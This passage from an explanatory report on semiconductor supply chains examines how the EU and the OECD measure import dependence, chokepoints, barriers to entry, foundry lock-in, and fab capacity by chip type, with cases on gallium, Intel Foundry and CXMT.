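1. **Concentration of imports.** They take the HHI of the non-EU countries that supply the product. The cut-off is 0.4.
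2. **Reliance on outside suppliers.** They divide imports from outside the EU by all imports, including those that one member state buys from another. The cut-off is 0.5.
3. **Scope for domestic substitution.** They divide imports from outside the EU by the EU's exports. Above 1, the EU buys more than it sells, so keeping its exports at home would not fill the gap.

A product that exceeds all three cut-offs counts as a dependence. The European Commission screened more than 5,000 products and found 137 dependences in the most sensitive industries. China supplied about half of them by value. The Commission considered 34 of the 137 more vulnerable because the EU had little chance of finding other suppliers or making the goods itself.

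For chips, the Commission uses a variant of this test in SCAN, its monitoring system. SCAN has two indicators of concentration: whether the largest source provides more than 50% of imports from outside the EU, and whether the HHI exceeds 0.4. It also has two indicators of substitutability. One is the ratio of imports to exports, with a cut-off of 1. The other, exposure, is imports divided by the sum of imports and EU production, with a cut-off of 60%. A product is at medium risk if it exceeds at least one cut-off of each kind, and at high risk if it exceeds all four.

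Gallium, a metal used in radio-frequency and power chips, exceeds all four cut-offs. In 2023 China supplied 84% of the EU's imports of unwrought gallium (metal that has not undergone significant processing). That share alone contributes 0.84² = 0.71 to the HHI of 0.72. The EU's exposure was 89%. It imported €7.0 million worth and exported €5.75 million, a ratio of 1.22, which is only just above the cut-off. Another €1.3 million of exports would have moved gallium from high to medium risk, even though China would have been no easier to replace.

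The JRC applied the test to 127 customs codes and found 23 products at risk in 2023: two raw materials, 13 other inputs, three kinds of equipment and five kinds of chips or chip parts. *Applying the SCAN methodology to the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Bonnet and Ciani, 2023) had found ten out of 74 for 2021. The JRC added many materials to the list between the two studies, so the rise doesn't show that Europe became more dependent. A selection of the 2023 results follows (DRAM is the working memory of computers).

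| Product | Largest source | HHI | Imports ÷ exports | Exposure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwrought gallium | China, 84% | 0.72 | 1.22 | 89% | High |
| Articles of germanium | China, 87% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 83% | High |
| Germanium oxides and zirconium dioxide | China, 52% | 0.33 | 4.00 | 65% | Medium |
| Diodes, except LEDs | China, 53% | 0.32 | 1.57 | 63% | Medium |
| DRAM up to 512 megabits | Taiwan, 56% | 0.396 | 5.61 | 95% | Medium |
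| DRAM above 512 megabits | Taiwan, 44% | 0.29 | 2.84 | 91% | None |
| Processors and controllers | Taiwan, 21% | 0.13 | 1.78 | 77% | None |

The most surprising result is in the last row, processors and controllers. This is by far the largest category, with €23.4 billion of imports, and it includes the advanced chips for which foundry capacity has an HHI of 6,458. In the trade data, the category's HHI is 0.13, or 1,300 on the same scale, because the customs code does not record the node. A processor for an AI data centre is counted with a cheap controller for a washing machine, and cheap controllers come from many countries. Meanwhile, the test flags DRAM of up to 512 megabits (64 megabytes), far less than an ordinary phone needs.

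Germanium's risk rating depends on the form in which it is traded. Articles made of germanium are at high risk. Germanium oxides are at medium risk, but their trade code also covers zirconium dioxide, and the JRC could not separate the two. Unwrought germanium is not at risk, because the EU exported €12.1 million worth and imported €2.9 million. Umicore, a Belgian company, recycles and processes germanium, but Europe may still depend on China for earlier stages that the code for unwrought germanium does not cover.

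The cut-offs are conventions. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, uses the same HHI and trade ratio but also tests stricter limits on the largest supplier's share, up to 95%. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, sets the cut-offs at 30% for the supplier's share and 0.25 for the HHI, but requires imports to be at least twice exports. It calculates the HHI from world exports, so its results are not directly comparable. Still, under its cut-offs, the larger DRAM chips in the table above would count as a dependence, and gallium would no longer count because the EU exports too much of it.

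Products near a cut-off can also move on and off the list from year to year. Of the 25 products the JRC found at risk in 2022, seven had dropped off the list a year later. Hydrogen bromide, which is used in etching, dropped off after Israel's share of imports fell from over 65% to below 50%. This seems to have been real diversification, as European importers bought more from countries such as the United States. But CEPII (2023), a French research centre, found enough products moving on and off such a list between 2014 and 2019 to question whether products selected this way are really vulnerable.

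Domestic production is harder to measure than trade. According to the JRC's table, the EU imported €197 million worth of thyristors (a kind of power switch) in 2023, 60% of it from China, with an exposure of 0.00. For that exposure figure to be correct, European factories would have had to make at least €39 billion worth of thyristors, most of what Europe spends on all its chips. The production data are almost certainly wrong or in the wrong category. The mistake could matter because the trade ratio for thyristors is below 1, and exposure is the only other indicator that could put them on the list. The JRC advises caution with the exposure figures.

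The trade data also don't show how much harm a shortage would do. *Quantifying strategic dependance* (2026) simulates a 10% rise in the price of all EU imports and ranks products by the resulting loss of welfare. The ranking only partly overlaps with the usual lists of strategic dependencies. Basic metals rank high even though their imports are only moderately concentrated, while many food and textile products with concentrated imports matter less because buyers can easily replace them.

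### Packaging, re-exports and hidden chips

Trade data mostly capture the last stage of production, so they can hide where a chip was made before it was packaged. Malaysia is the EU's largest source of analog chips, with 20% of imports, but the JRC points out that Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics all have subsidiaries there. Some of these imports are probably chips made from wafers that came from European fabs and that European companies packaged in their own Malaysian plants.

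Such chips still belong in the count, though. Nexperia made wafers in Europe and sent them to China for packaging, and in October 2025 China stopped the packaged chips from leaving. A map of wafer capacity would have counted these chips as European. Trade data counted them as Chinese even though most of the work took place in Europe, and this correctly showed which country could stop delivery.

Goods that pass through a country cause a different error. If a distributor in Singapore resells a Taiwanese chip to Germany, the EU can appear less dependent on Taiwan than it is. If a Dutch distributor resells Taiwanese chips to Britain, they count as EU exports, and the substitution test treats them as a sign of European production. Arjona, Connell García and Herghelegiu (2023), in *An enhanced methodology to monitor the EU's strategic dependencies and vulnerabilities*, revised the Commission's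 test with trade data corrected for re-exports and found 204 dependent products instead of 137. They explain in World Commerce Review that uncorrected data can make the list too long or too short.

No correction of this kind accounts for the chips inside imported phones and servers. Design software and licensed blocks are also missing from the data, because nothing physical crosses the border.

American trade data have similar limits. The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* counts 69 early-stage inputs and finds that, for 30 of them, at least half of US imports come from a single country. None of its 15 categories of finished chips and devices is that concentrated, and it concludes that the vulnerability lies more in the inputs than in chipmaking. That may be true of sulphuric acid and graphite, but the finding for chips may be largely due to the categories being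 so broad, as with the EU's processors.

### Tracing indirect dependence

To count chips inside other goods, Haramboure and colleagues used an input-output table, a grid of what each industry in each country buys from every other. Suppose a German carmaker buys $10 of control units for every $100 of cars, and the Hungarian company that makes the units buys $20 of Taiwanese chips for every $100 of units. The carmaker imports nothing from Taiwan, yet every $100 of its cars needs $2 of Taiwanese chips.

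A real car has thousands of such links, and some run in circles, since chipmakers also buy cars. Economists handle this with a matrix, A, whose entries are the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output. If Y is what final customers buy, industries have to produce Y, plus the inputs for it (AY), plus the inputs for those inputs (A²Y), and so on. The sum is total output, X:

X = Y + AY + A²Y + … = (I − A)⁻¹Y

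Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The study uses X to calculate each industry's "foreign input reliance" on chips, meaning the value of foreign chip production that goes into each dollar of the industry's output, however many borders the chips have crossed.

The main difficulty was that standard tables group chips with computers and phones. Haramboure and colleagues separated them using detailed national tables from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia, economies that together produced 75% of the industry's value added. For other countries, they borrowed coefficients from similar ones, using Malaysia's for China and the average of Japan's and the United States' for EU countries. They then adjusted the table's chip imports to match recorded trade.

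Chips made up about 8% of the value of finished electronics in 2018, compared with 2% for coal, oil and gas. In six other industries, including vehicles and machinery, chips mattered about as much as these fuels. China, South Korea and Taiwan produced around 60% of the chip industry's value added, up from about 20% in 1995. Asian economies depend on chips mostly through their electronics industries, while the United States and most of Europe depend on them more through vehicles, machinery and other manufacturing.

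The method is good at tracing a chip through several countries but poor at estimating what happens if the chip is missing. It counts a $1 controller as $1, even though a carmaker that lacks one loses the sale of a whole car. It also has no information on stocks or substitutes. The table leaves out machinery, which national accounts treat as investment and not as an input, so it shows no dependence on ASML. The Malaysian pattern may also fit China badly, since Malaysia is known mainly for packaging and testing while China also has many fabs and chip designers. Because China is one of the largest producers, a poor fit could affect the results for everyone who buys from it.

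### The 65% rule

Policy documents often use a much simpler test: a step is a chokepoint if one region holds more than 65% of the world market. The European Parliamentary Research Service repeats a count of more than 50 such points in the chip supply chain, taken from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act uses the same percentage to limit the EU's dependence on individual countries. By 2030, no single non-EU country should supply more than 65% of the EU's consumption of any strategic raw material at any relevant stage of processing. China provided about 75% of the EU's unwrought gallium in 2023, according to a rough calculation from the JRC's figures.

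The 65% threshold is a reasonable quick screen. A region with that share contributes 65² = 4,225 to the HHI, so every step that meets the rule would also exceed the EU's cut-off of 4,000. The rule is easier to apply than the HHI because it requires only the largest region's share. But no evidence suggests that risk jumps at 65%, and losing a region with 42% of memory capacity would also be a disaster.

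The result also depends on how a region is defined. Memory is well below the threshold if South Korea counts as a region, but far above it, at 93%, if East Asia does. The narrower definition suits assessing the risk from a natural disaster or an export ban, while the broader one is closer to what a war that closed East Asian shipping routes would put at risk.

A count of chokepoints depends even more on how finely the analyst divides the chain. Japan had 48% of the world market for assembly equipment in 2023, which does not make it a chokepoint under the rule. But when the JRC splits that market by type of machine, Japan has 92% of the machines that cut wafers into chips, while Singapore has 81% of the machines that attach wires to the chips and 97% of integrated assembly systems, a market worth about $20 million a year. Splitting the market therefore adds at least three chokepoints to the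 count. The finer division is more realistic, since a wafer cutter cannot attach wires, but it makes the total of "more than 50" nearly meaningless as a measure of how fragile the chain is.

A high share also matters less where other producers could replace the supplier. The United States supplies 80% of the ultra-pure silicon that the EU imports, but the EU exports about ten times as much as it imports. If the EU applied the 65% rule to its imports, this silicon would still look like a serious dependence.

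## What makes a step hard to enter or a supplier hard to replace?

A market can become less concentrated when new producers enter or when customers shift orders to smaller existing producers. Barriers to entry are the costs, skills, rights and delays that keep new producers out, while lock-in keeps customers with their present supplier.

A concentrated step is a lasting risk only if entry is hard or customer lock-in is high. Suppose one company makes nearly all the plastic trays that carry packaged chips between factories, and its plant burns down. Other plastics companies could start making trays within weeks, and chipmakers could use them at once, so any shortage would be brief. If trays were hard to make, customers would have no other supplier to switch to. If trays were easy to make but every customer had to test them for a year, new suppliers couldn't sell any until the tests were finished.

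### What keeps newcomers out

Much of a chipmaker's expertise is process knowledge, such as which temperature, gas flow and timing work well on a particular machine. The European Commission notes that companies build up this knowledge over years and that it stays with their engineers and in their trade secrets. A competitor can therefore buy the same machine without knowing which settings to use.

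Patents are easier to get past than trade secrets. A patent describes the invention publicly, normally expires after 20 years, and its owner can license it to others. A trade secret has no expiry date and usually reaches a newcomer through a partnership or engineers who change jobs. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier, since other Asian economies with similar policies were US allies with better access to that technology.

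The cost of a fab varies a lot with the chips it makes. Bown and Wang (2024) put a new fab at around $20 billion, the lower end of the European Commission's range for leading-edge fabs. Goldberg and colleagues give about $2 billion, presumably for a less advanced fab.

A newcomer that can raise the money also has to keep the fab busy. Suppose a company spends $20 billion on a fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month, and writes off the cost over five years. That comes to about $6,700 per wafer if the fab runs full and about $13,300 if it runs half empty. An established foundry can fill its lines with orders from many customers, but a newcomer has to win over customers who would rather see the fab working first. The European Commission describes a similar chicken-and-egg problem for the EU, where hardly anyone designs leading-edge chips for mass production, so a new fab would have few local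 customers.

Location also makes entry harder, because the big manufacturers have specialised suppliers, equipment technicians and many trained engineers nearby, and a newcomer elsewhere has to bring them in or do without them. Even TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment.

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, rate assembly, testing and packaging as the easiest part of the chain to enter, because it depends more on labour. That is probably still true of ordinary packaging, but it is less true of high-bandwidth memory, where a shortage of stacking and advanced packaging capacity limits how many finished chips the industry can ship.

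### How much does experience lower costs?

Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, which economists call learning by doing. Most of the saving comes from higher yields, the share of chips on a wafer that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be defective when production of a new chip begins, and less than 10% once the producer has enough experience.

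The usual measure is the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time cumulative output doubles. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit and Q is cumulative output, the cost of the latest unit is:

C = C₁Q⁻ᵇ

The learning rate is then 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. At a rate of 20%, b is 0.32, and five doublings of output cut the cost by about two-thirds.

For years the standard figure for chips was 28%, but the evidence for it was weak. Irwin and Klenow traced it through a 1983 government report to a 1974 *Business Week* article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The department had compared average chip prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, using data from an investment bank's newsletter, without controlling for anything else that might have lowered prices.

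Irwin and Klenow used better data, which covered each firm's quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They estimated an average learning rate of 20%. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. The working paper *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* also studies DRAM, but accounts for each firm making several products at once. It finds less learning overall, and that learning is greatest at the start of a product's life.

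Goldberg and colleagues provide a more recent estimate, for foundries. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which fabless firms reported what they had paid for wafers and in which country the foundry was. Foundries don't publish their costs, so the study inferred them from prices with a model of how foundries compete. The result depends heavily on whose experience the model counts:

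- If foundries learn only from their own output of the same technology, the learning rate is 4.5%.
- If they also learn from their other technologies, it is 12.4%.
- If they learn from foundries in other countries too, it is 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4% to 27.9%.

Latecomers started with low prices. When Chinese foundries began selling 90 nm wafers, they charged less than the Taiwanese and Japanese foundries that had pioneered the process, and then lowered their prices slowly. That slow fall implies little learning in a model that counts only China's own output, but a model with spillovers attributes part of the low starting price to what Taiwan and Japan had already learned.

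Subsidies could also explain a low starting price. The model allows for a constant subsidy in each country but not for one paid only in the early years. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule this out for China, though they note that latecomers in other countries also started with low prices. The data also end in 2019, before the United States imposed its broadest chip controls on China, so a Chinese foundry may now learn less from the rest of the world.

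A high learning rate doesn't necessarily make a high barrier, because newcomers can learn from others. Suppose an established producer has made 320,000 wafers with a certain process, a newcomer has made 10,000, and nobody else uses the process. With Goldberg and colleagues' highest estimate, a rival's wafer teaches a foundry 0.14 times as much as its own. The newcomer then has the equivalent of 10,000 + 0.14 × 320,000 = 54,800 wafers of experience. Its costs compare with the established producer's as follows:

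| Estimate | Learning rate | Value of a rival's wafer | Newcomer's unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and colleagues, own output only | 4.5% | 0 | 1.3 times as high |
| Goldberg and colleagues, with spillovers | 22.3% | 0.14 | 1.9 times as high |
| Irwin and Klenow | 20% | 0.33 | 1.4 times as high |
| The same rate without spillovers | 20% | 0 | 3.1 times as high |

The calculation leaves out experience with other processes, which would usually favour the established producer. A leader can also stay ahead longer if such experience carries over to new generations, but studies disagree on how much it does. Irwin and Klenow found that it helped in only two of the seven DRAM generations, so challengers got a fairly fresh start with each new one. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that experience carried over widely in EPROMs, another type of memory chip. It seems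 to matter among foundries too, which may partly explain why TSMC has led for several generations.

Established producers also charge less so that they can sell more and gain production experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese foundries would have charged about 9% more if they had ignored the value of that experience. A newcomer therefore faces low prices when its own costs are highest.

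### What keeps customers from leaving

Chip designers usually buy EDA software as a suite. One tool turns a description of the chip's functions into a network of logic gates, another arranges and wires the gates, and others check the result. If the last check finds a signal that arrives too late, engineers go back and repeat a few steps. The tools exchange data throughout this process, so replacing one can cause problems in the others. Foundries also have to verify that the tools give correct results for their processes. According to the European Commission, small vendors and open-source projects have no complete set of tools that foundries have verified for leading-edge processes, and the Chinese vendor Empyrean mainly serves customers in China. The three big vendors' combined share rose to about 80% when Synopsys bought the simulation company Ansys in 2025.

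A chip design also ties its owner to a foundry, because it uses that foundry's design rules and ready-made components for a particular process. A company that moves a chip to another foundry can keep the logic, but it has to redo the layout, repeat the checks, buy new photomasks and qualify the finished chip again. The other foundry may not have a suitable process. In the OECD's example, a 40 nm radio-frequency process would be of little use for a power-management chip made at 40 nm. If the chip also relies on the first foundry's advanced packaging, the company has to replace that too. The OECD thinks this is why most leading foundries now sell manufacturing and packaging together.

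Goldberg and colleagues estimate that when foundries in one country raise their prices by 1% relative to foundries elsewhere with the same node and wafer size, they sell about 16% fewer wafers. Such a strong reaction seems to contradict the idea that customers are firmly locked in. The likely explanation is that a company can compare foundries freely before it starts a design but not afterwards. The survey covers orders, not the history of each design, so it can't be used to test this. If the explanation is right, lock-in lasts about as long as a chip stays in production, which may be a year or two for a phone processor and well over a decade for a chip in a car.

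Suppliers of gases and chemicals are hard to replace because a fab has to qualify the new product, which takes weeks or months and uses engineers' time and test wafers. According to the European Commission, a fab usually has to requalify a gas even when the same supplier changes its production site. A supplier that moves production to a safer country can therefore cause its customers some of the same work and delay as switching suppliers. The Commission gives no typical time for substituting photoresist but calls the process "slow and risky".

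### How a map could score replaceability

For each item, a map could turn Hess and Kleinhans's questions about barriers and lock-in into three numbers: the time and the cost of replacing a lost supplier, and the number of suppliers that customers have already qualified.

The time to replace a supplier should include both production and qualification. Suppose a fab has two months' stock of a gas, another supplier needs one month to deliver, and qualification takes four months. The fab will be short of the gas for 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 months. If the other supplier first has to build a plant, which takes two years, the shortage lasts 24 + 4 − 2 = 26 months. Some of the testing can overlap with construction, so these are upper estimates.

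The number of qualified suppliers matters because a fab needs so many inputs. If a fab uses 400 chemicals, each from a single supplier with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a long stoppage in any year, the chance of at least one such stoppage is about 33% a year. With two independent suppliers for each chemical, the chance that both suppliers of at least one chemical have a long stoppage in the same year is about 0.04%. Real suppliers are rarely that independent, and one export ban can stop all those in the same country. The map should therefore also count the qualified suppliers outside the dominant country.

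Refined gallium and the photoresist for EUV lithography are both highly concentrated, but they would get different scores. Producers extract gallium mainly from the liquid in which alumina refineries dissolve bauxite. The method is well known, and the obstacle is mostly commercial. Chinese producers sell cheaply, and the EU imported only €7.0 million worth of unwrought gallium in 2023, so a competitor would take a considerable risk for little reward. A German plant at Stade stopped extracting gallium in 2016, when prices were low. The Greek company Metlen announced in January 2025 that it would produce 50 tonnes a year by 2028, which suggests a replacement time of about three years. Customers should find it fairly easy to switch suppliers, since gallium is an element and they can test its purity or refine it further.

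Photoresist suppliers are much harder to replace. A new supplier has to find a formula that works, make it with almost no contamination and adjust it to a particular fab. South Korea's Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests for an EUV resist in late 2021, more than two years after the dispute with Japan gave both companies a reason to hurry. Dongjin already made older kinds of resist, so a complete newcomer would probably take longer.

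On a scale from 1 (easy to replace) to 3 (hard), the scores might look like this:

| Measure | What earns a 3 | Refined gallium | EUV photoresist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to replace | More than two years | 3 | 3 |
| Cost to the customer | Joint development or a risk to output | 1 | 3 |
| Qualified suppliers outside the dominant country | None | 2 | 2 or 3, depending on the fab |

The scores are rough, and adding them up would hide the most useful distinction, which is between steps that are hard to enter and suppliers that are hard to replace. Gallium production is hard to enter, so a government could guarantee a price to a new producer or keep a stockpile. At 2023 prices, a year of the EU's unwrought gallium imports would cost far less than one EUV machine, and the metal keeps for years. Photoresist spoils within months, so a stockpile helps only briefly. Helping fabs qualify a second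 supplier before they need one would be more useful. Fabs may otherwise put this off because the tests cost money and bring no immediate benefit.

### Intel's search for foundry customers

When Intel launched its current foundry business in 2021, it already had most of what a newcomer lacks, including fabs, patents, capital and decades of manufacturing experience. The European Commission cites the business's difficulties as evidence that customers stick firmly to their existing foundries. On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for 18A, the company's newest manufacturing process. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, describes this as a milestone Intel had been chasing for years.

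The deal may still be small. The customer, whom Intel has not named, will use an improved version of 18A called 18A-P (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). This version entered trial production in June, and Intel has disclosed neither the volume nor the date of mass production (Park (박), 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). Foundry revenue rose 58% from a year earlier to $6.7 billion in the third quarter, but this includes sales to Intel's own divisions (Xinhua, 2026, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*). The business lost $1.9 billion, even though Intel had cut the cost of 18A by 40% (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

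The slow start could also have had causes other than lock-in. Intel had fallen behind TSMC after years of manufacturing delays, and some potential customers sell processors that compete with Intel's. Either problem might have kept customers away even if switching had been free.

Packaging may be an easier way in, because a customer can use Intel's packaging and still have another foundry make its chips. Microsoft has agreed to use Intel's packaging technology under a separate deal. Some foundry customers are also considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure capacity (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*). Intel says it doesn't need the money, but prepayments would reduce the risk of building a fab that stays half empty. Intel's next process, 14A, is due to reach high-volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to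 14A mass production in 2028*), so customers who want a second source of the most advanced chips will have to wait.

### CXMT's entry into memory

The Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016, had much less experience than Intel but chose an easier product to sell, DRAM memory chips. These follow common industry standards, so a computer maker can switch suppliers without redesigning its product, though it still has to test the new chips. CXMT also acquired technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and licensed its patents.

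CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Park (박, 2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Its estimated share for the second quarter of 2026 is 7% in Chen (2026), *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*, but 10% in TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026).

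The market is still concentrated. Samsung had 38% in the third quarter, SK Hynix 29% and Micron 21%, so the HHI was about 2,800 by company and just over 5,000 by country of headquarters. But for a Chinese computer maker worried about foreign export controls, a domestic supplier makes far more difference than one would expect from those numbers.

CXMT has also grown during the memory shortage. Worldwide DRAM revenue more than quadrupled in a year to about $200 billion in the quarter, mostly because prices rose. CXMT's gross margin was 89.5%, so its chips cost only about a tenth of their selling price to make. At such prices, a producer with much higher costs than Samsung could still make a large profit. CXMT's market share is therefore good evidence that it can make DRAM in volume, but not that it has caught up on cost. The European Commission expects the shortage to last until at least 2027,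 so it may be some time before prices fall enough to show whether it has.

Money is no longer much of an obstacle for CXMT. Soon after its shares began trading in the summer of 2026, investors valued the company at about $545 billion, according to Chen. Its access to foreign equipment is less certain because of export controls. It also needs more customers abroad, and Counterpoint expects its share to grow a lot if it wins large foreign computer makers as customers.

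High-bandwidth memory will be harder to enter than ordinary DRAM. Makers have to stack and connect the chips, then qualify the result with the designer of a particular AI processor, so customers can't switch suppliers as easily. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share of the whole DRAM market could fall as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

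## How are chips and factories sorted by technology type?

The OECD's 2024 taxonomy, *Chips, nodes and wafers*, classifies both chips and the factories (fabs) that make them, to help governments judge what customers can do when a fab stops production. Customers can either use a different chip or have another fab make the same one. The second option works only if the other fab can make the chip without much new equipment, which a count of fabs by country doesn't show.

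### What the OECD records about a factory

The taxonomy divides chips into four types. Logic chips process data, memory chips store it, analog chips handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage, and "others" covers the rest. An AI processor is a logic chip, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it is classed as memory.

Kotasthane (2024), in *Chips, Nodes and Wafers*, a summary of the OECD paper for Indian readers, lists three groups of information that belong in the record of each fab:

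- **General information:** the location, the owner and its nationality, the business model, the year production began, and whether the fab is planned, under construction, operating or closed.
- **Capability:** the types of chip the fab can make, its node, wafer diameter, kind of transistor, process technologies and semiconductor material.
- **Capacity:** the number of wafers it can start each month and the size of its cleanroom.

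For example, Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese foundry PSMC are building a fab at Dholera in India. Its record would show a foundry under construction that will make logic chips on silicon at 28 to 110 nm, with a target of about 50,000 wafers a month. A smaller fab at Bhubaneswar will make power chips from silicon carbide, for which node size matters little. The capability fields, unlike the capacity fields, show that neither fab could take over the other's work.

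The taxonomy covers only front-end fabs, so it leaves out Micron's packaging plant at Sanand, which opened in February 2026. Kotasthane complains that this makes India's chip industry look smaller than it is. The line between front-end and back-end work is also becoming less clear. Some advanced packages contain an interposer, a piece of silicon whose wiring connects the chips on top of it, and companies have to make interposers in front-end fabs.

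### Node ranges and chip types

The OECD first used the taxonomy on a large scale in *The chip landscape*, its December 2025 study of fab capacity by Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Sabhyata Jha. Kleinhans had earlier drawn up questions for such maps with Julia Hess. The study sorts capacity into seven node ranges. The seventh presumably covers everything from 300 nm up, and the OECD describes the other six as follows.

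| Node range | Typical products |
|---|---|
| Below 6 nm | AI processors, phone processors, fast server chips |
| 6 to below 22 nm | Mostly memory, by capacity |
| 22 to below 45 nm | Many kinds, including microcontrollers |
| 45 to below 90 nm | Radio-frequency and mixed-signal chips, microcontrollers, embedded memory |
| 90 to below 180 nm | Power-management, mixed-signal and analog chips |
| 180 to below 300 nm | Separate power components, analog chips |

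The ranges partly follow changes in technology. At 5 nm and below, a fab needs EUV lithography. Below 22 nm, logic chips change from flat transistors to FinFETs, in which current flows through a raised fin. These chips are harder to design and more expensive to produce. At 40 nm and below, a fab needs immersion lithography, which prints finer lines by shining deep ultraviolet light through a film of water.

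The meaning of a node in nanometres depends on the type of chip. For logic, it is largely a marketing label. DRAM makers measure half the distance between repeated features in the memory cells, while makers of NAND flash, which stores data without power, increasingly count the layers they stack. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity is between 6 and 22 nm, but most of it belongs to Samsung and SK Hynix and makes memory, so this share does not show a huge lead in advanced processors.

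The OECD therefore also sorted fabs by the type of chip they can make, expanding the taxonomy's four types into six. It split logic into advanced (below 20 nm) and mature (20 nm and above), and memory into commodity memory (DRAM and NAND) and specialty memory such as NOR flash, which often holds a device's built-in software. The other two types are analog chips, and power and discrete chips. The OECD set these boundaries only for this study and has invited governments to suggest better ones.

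### How to count wafers

The usual unit of capacity is wafer starts per month (WSPM), the largest number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of how many it actually processes.

Fabs use wafers of different sizes, so analysts convert them to a common size by area. The most modern fabs use wafers 300 mm across, while many older ones use 200 mm:

300 mm wafer ÷ 200 mm wafer = (π × 150²) ÷ (π × 100²) = 2.25

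A memory fab that can start 150,000 to 200,000 wafers of 300 mm a month has a capacity of 337,500 to 450,000 in 200 mm equivalents. The OECD gives all its totals in this unit, but the European Commission often uses 300 mm equivalents. The Commission puts the EU's capacity in 2023 at 1.07 million wafers a month, or 2.4 million in 200 mm equivalents. The OECD's figure for 2025 is about 2 million, which is nearly double the Commission's original figure but about a sixth below the converted one. That shortfall probably reflects different sources, since European companies did not close a sixth of their capacity in those two years.

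Converting by area slightly understates what a larger wafer can produce, because less of it goes to waste at the edge. A common approximation for the number of whole chips on a wafer is:

N = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one chip. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips at the edge. For chips of 100 mm², a 200 mm wafer holds about 270 and a 300 mm wafer about 640, or 2.37 times as many.

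Chip size makes a much bigger difference. A 300 mm wafer holds about 65 large AI processors of 800 mm² each, or more than 17,000 power chips of 4 mm² each, including faulty ones. WSPM also doesn't reflect how many layers the fab builds on each wafer. It works reasonably well for comparing two DRAM fabs, but a country's total WSPM is a poor guide to how many chips the country makes or what they are worth.

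### Where the capacity is

The OECD database contains 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production, 53 are under construction and 54 are planned. The total includes 145 research and pilot lines. Most of the data come from two commercial providers, SEMI (the chip industry's international association) and TechInsights (a research company). SEMI's files date from the third quarter of 2025, and TechInsights' from September 2024 and the summer of 2023. OECD staff corrected and supplemented them with company accounts, interviews, news reports and information from governments.

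Ten companies hold about half of the capacity in production. Five countries (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) hold 87% of total capacity in production, and their ranking changes with the type of chip. For each type, the table lists the three locations with the most capacity, in millions of 200 mm wafer equivalents a month, and the number of fabs that can make that type. The last column gives the share of those fabs that make no other type.

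| Chip type | Largest capacity by location | Fabs | Make nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | Taiwan 1.55, United States 0.84, China 0.39 | 48 | 96% |
| Mature logic | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 | 244 | About 25% |
| Analog | China 3.64, Taiwan 2.09, United States 1.90 | 345 | 27% |
| Power and discrete | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 | 475 | 54% |
| Commodity memory | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 | 79 | Over 88% |
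| Specialty memory | Taiwan 1.18, China 0.92, United States 0.67 | 72 | 1% |

China leads in three of the six types, and only China and Taiwan rank in the top five in all six. The United States would too if companies built all the memory fabs they have announced there, with a capacity of 1.71 million wafers a month.

New fabs in China would add 0.81 million wafers a month of mature logic capacity, three times as much as those in Japan and Germany combined. The OECD found no upcoming mature logic capacity in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. In advanced logic, the United States would add 0.62 million wafers a month and Taiwan 0.47 million, but Taiwan would still have more capacity in total.

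Companies may never build some of these fabs. Intel cancelled its planned fab at Magdeburg in Germany, and ams-Osram scaled back an expansion in Malaysia two years after starting construction. The figures for upcoming fabs include some that are nearly ready and others where work may not begin for five years.

### Which fabs could stand in for one another?

Of the 48 fabs that can make advanced logic, 46 make nothing else. The 48 have an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, compared with 47,000 for mature logic fabs, so their total capacity is about 3.5 million wafers a month. If Taiwan's 1.55 million stopped, the fabs elsewhere would have about 1.9 million, much of it already in use. Mature fabs couldn't make up the difference because they lack the necessary machines.

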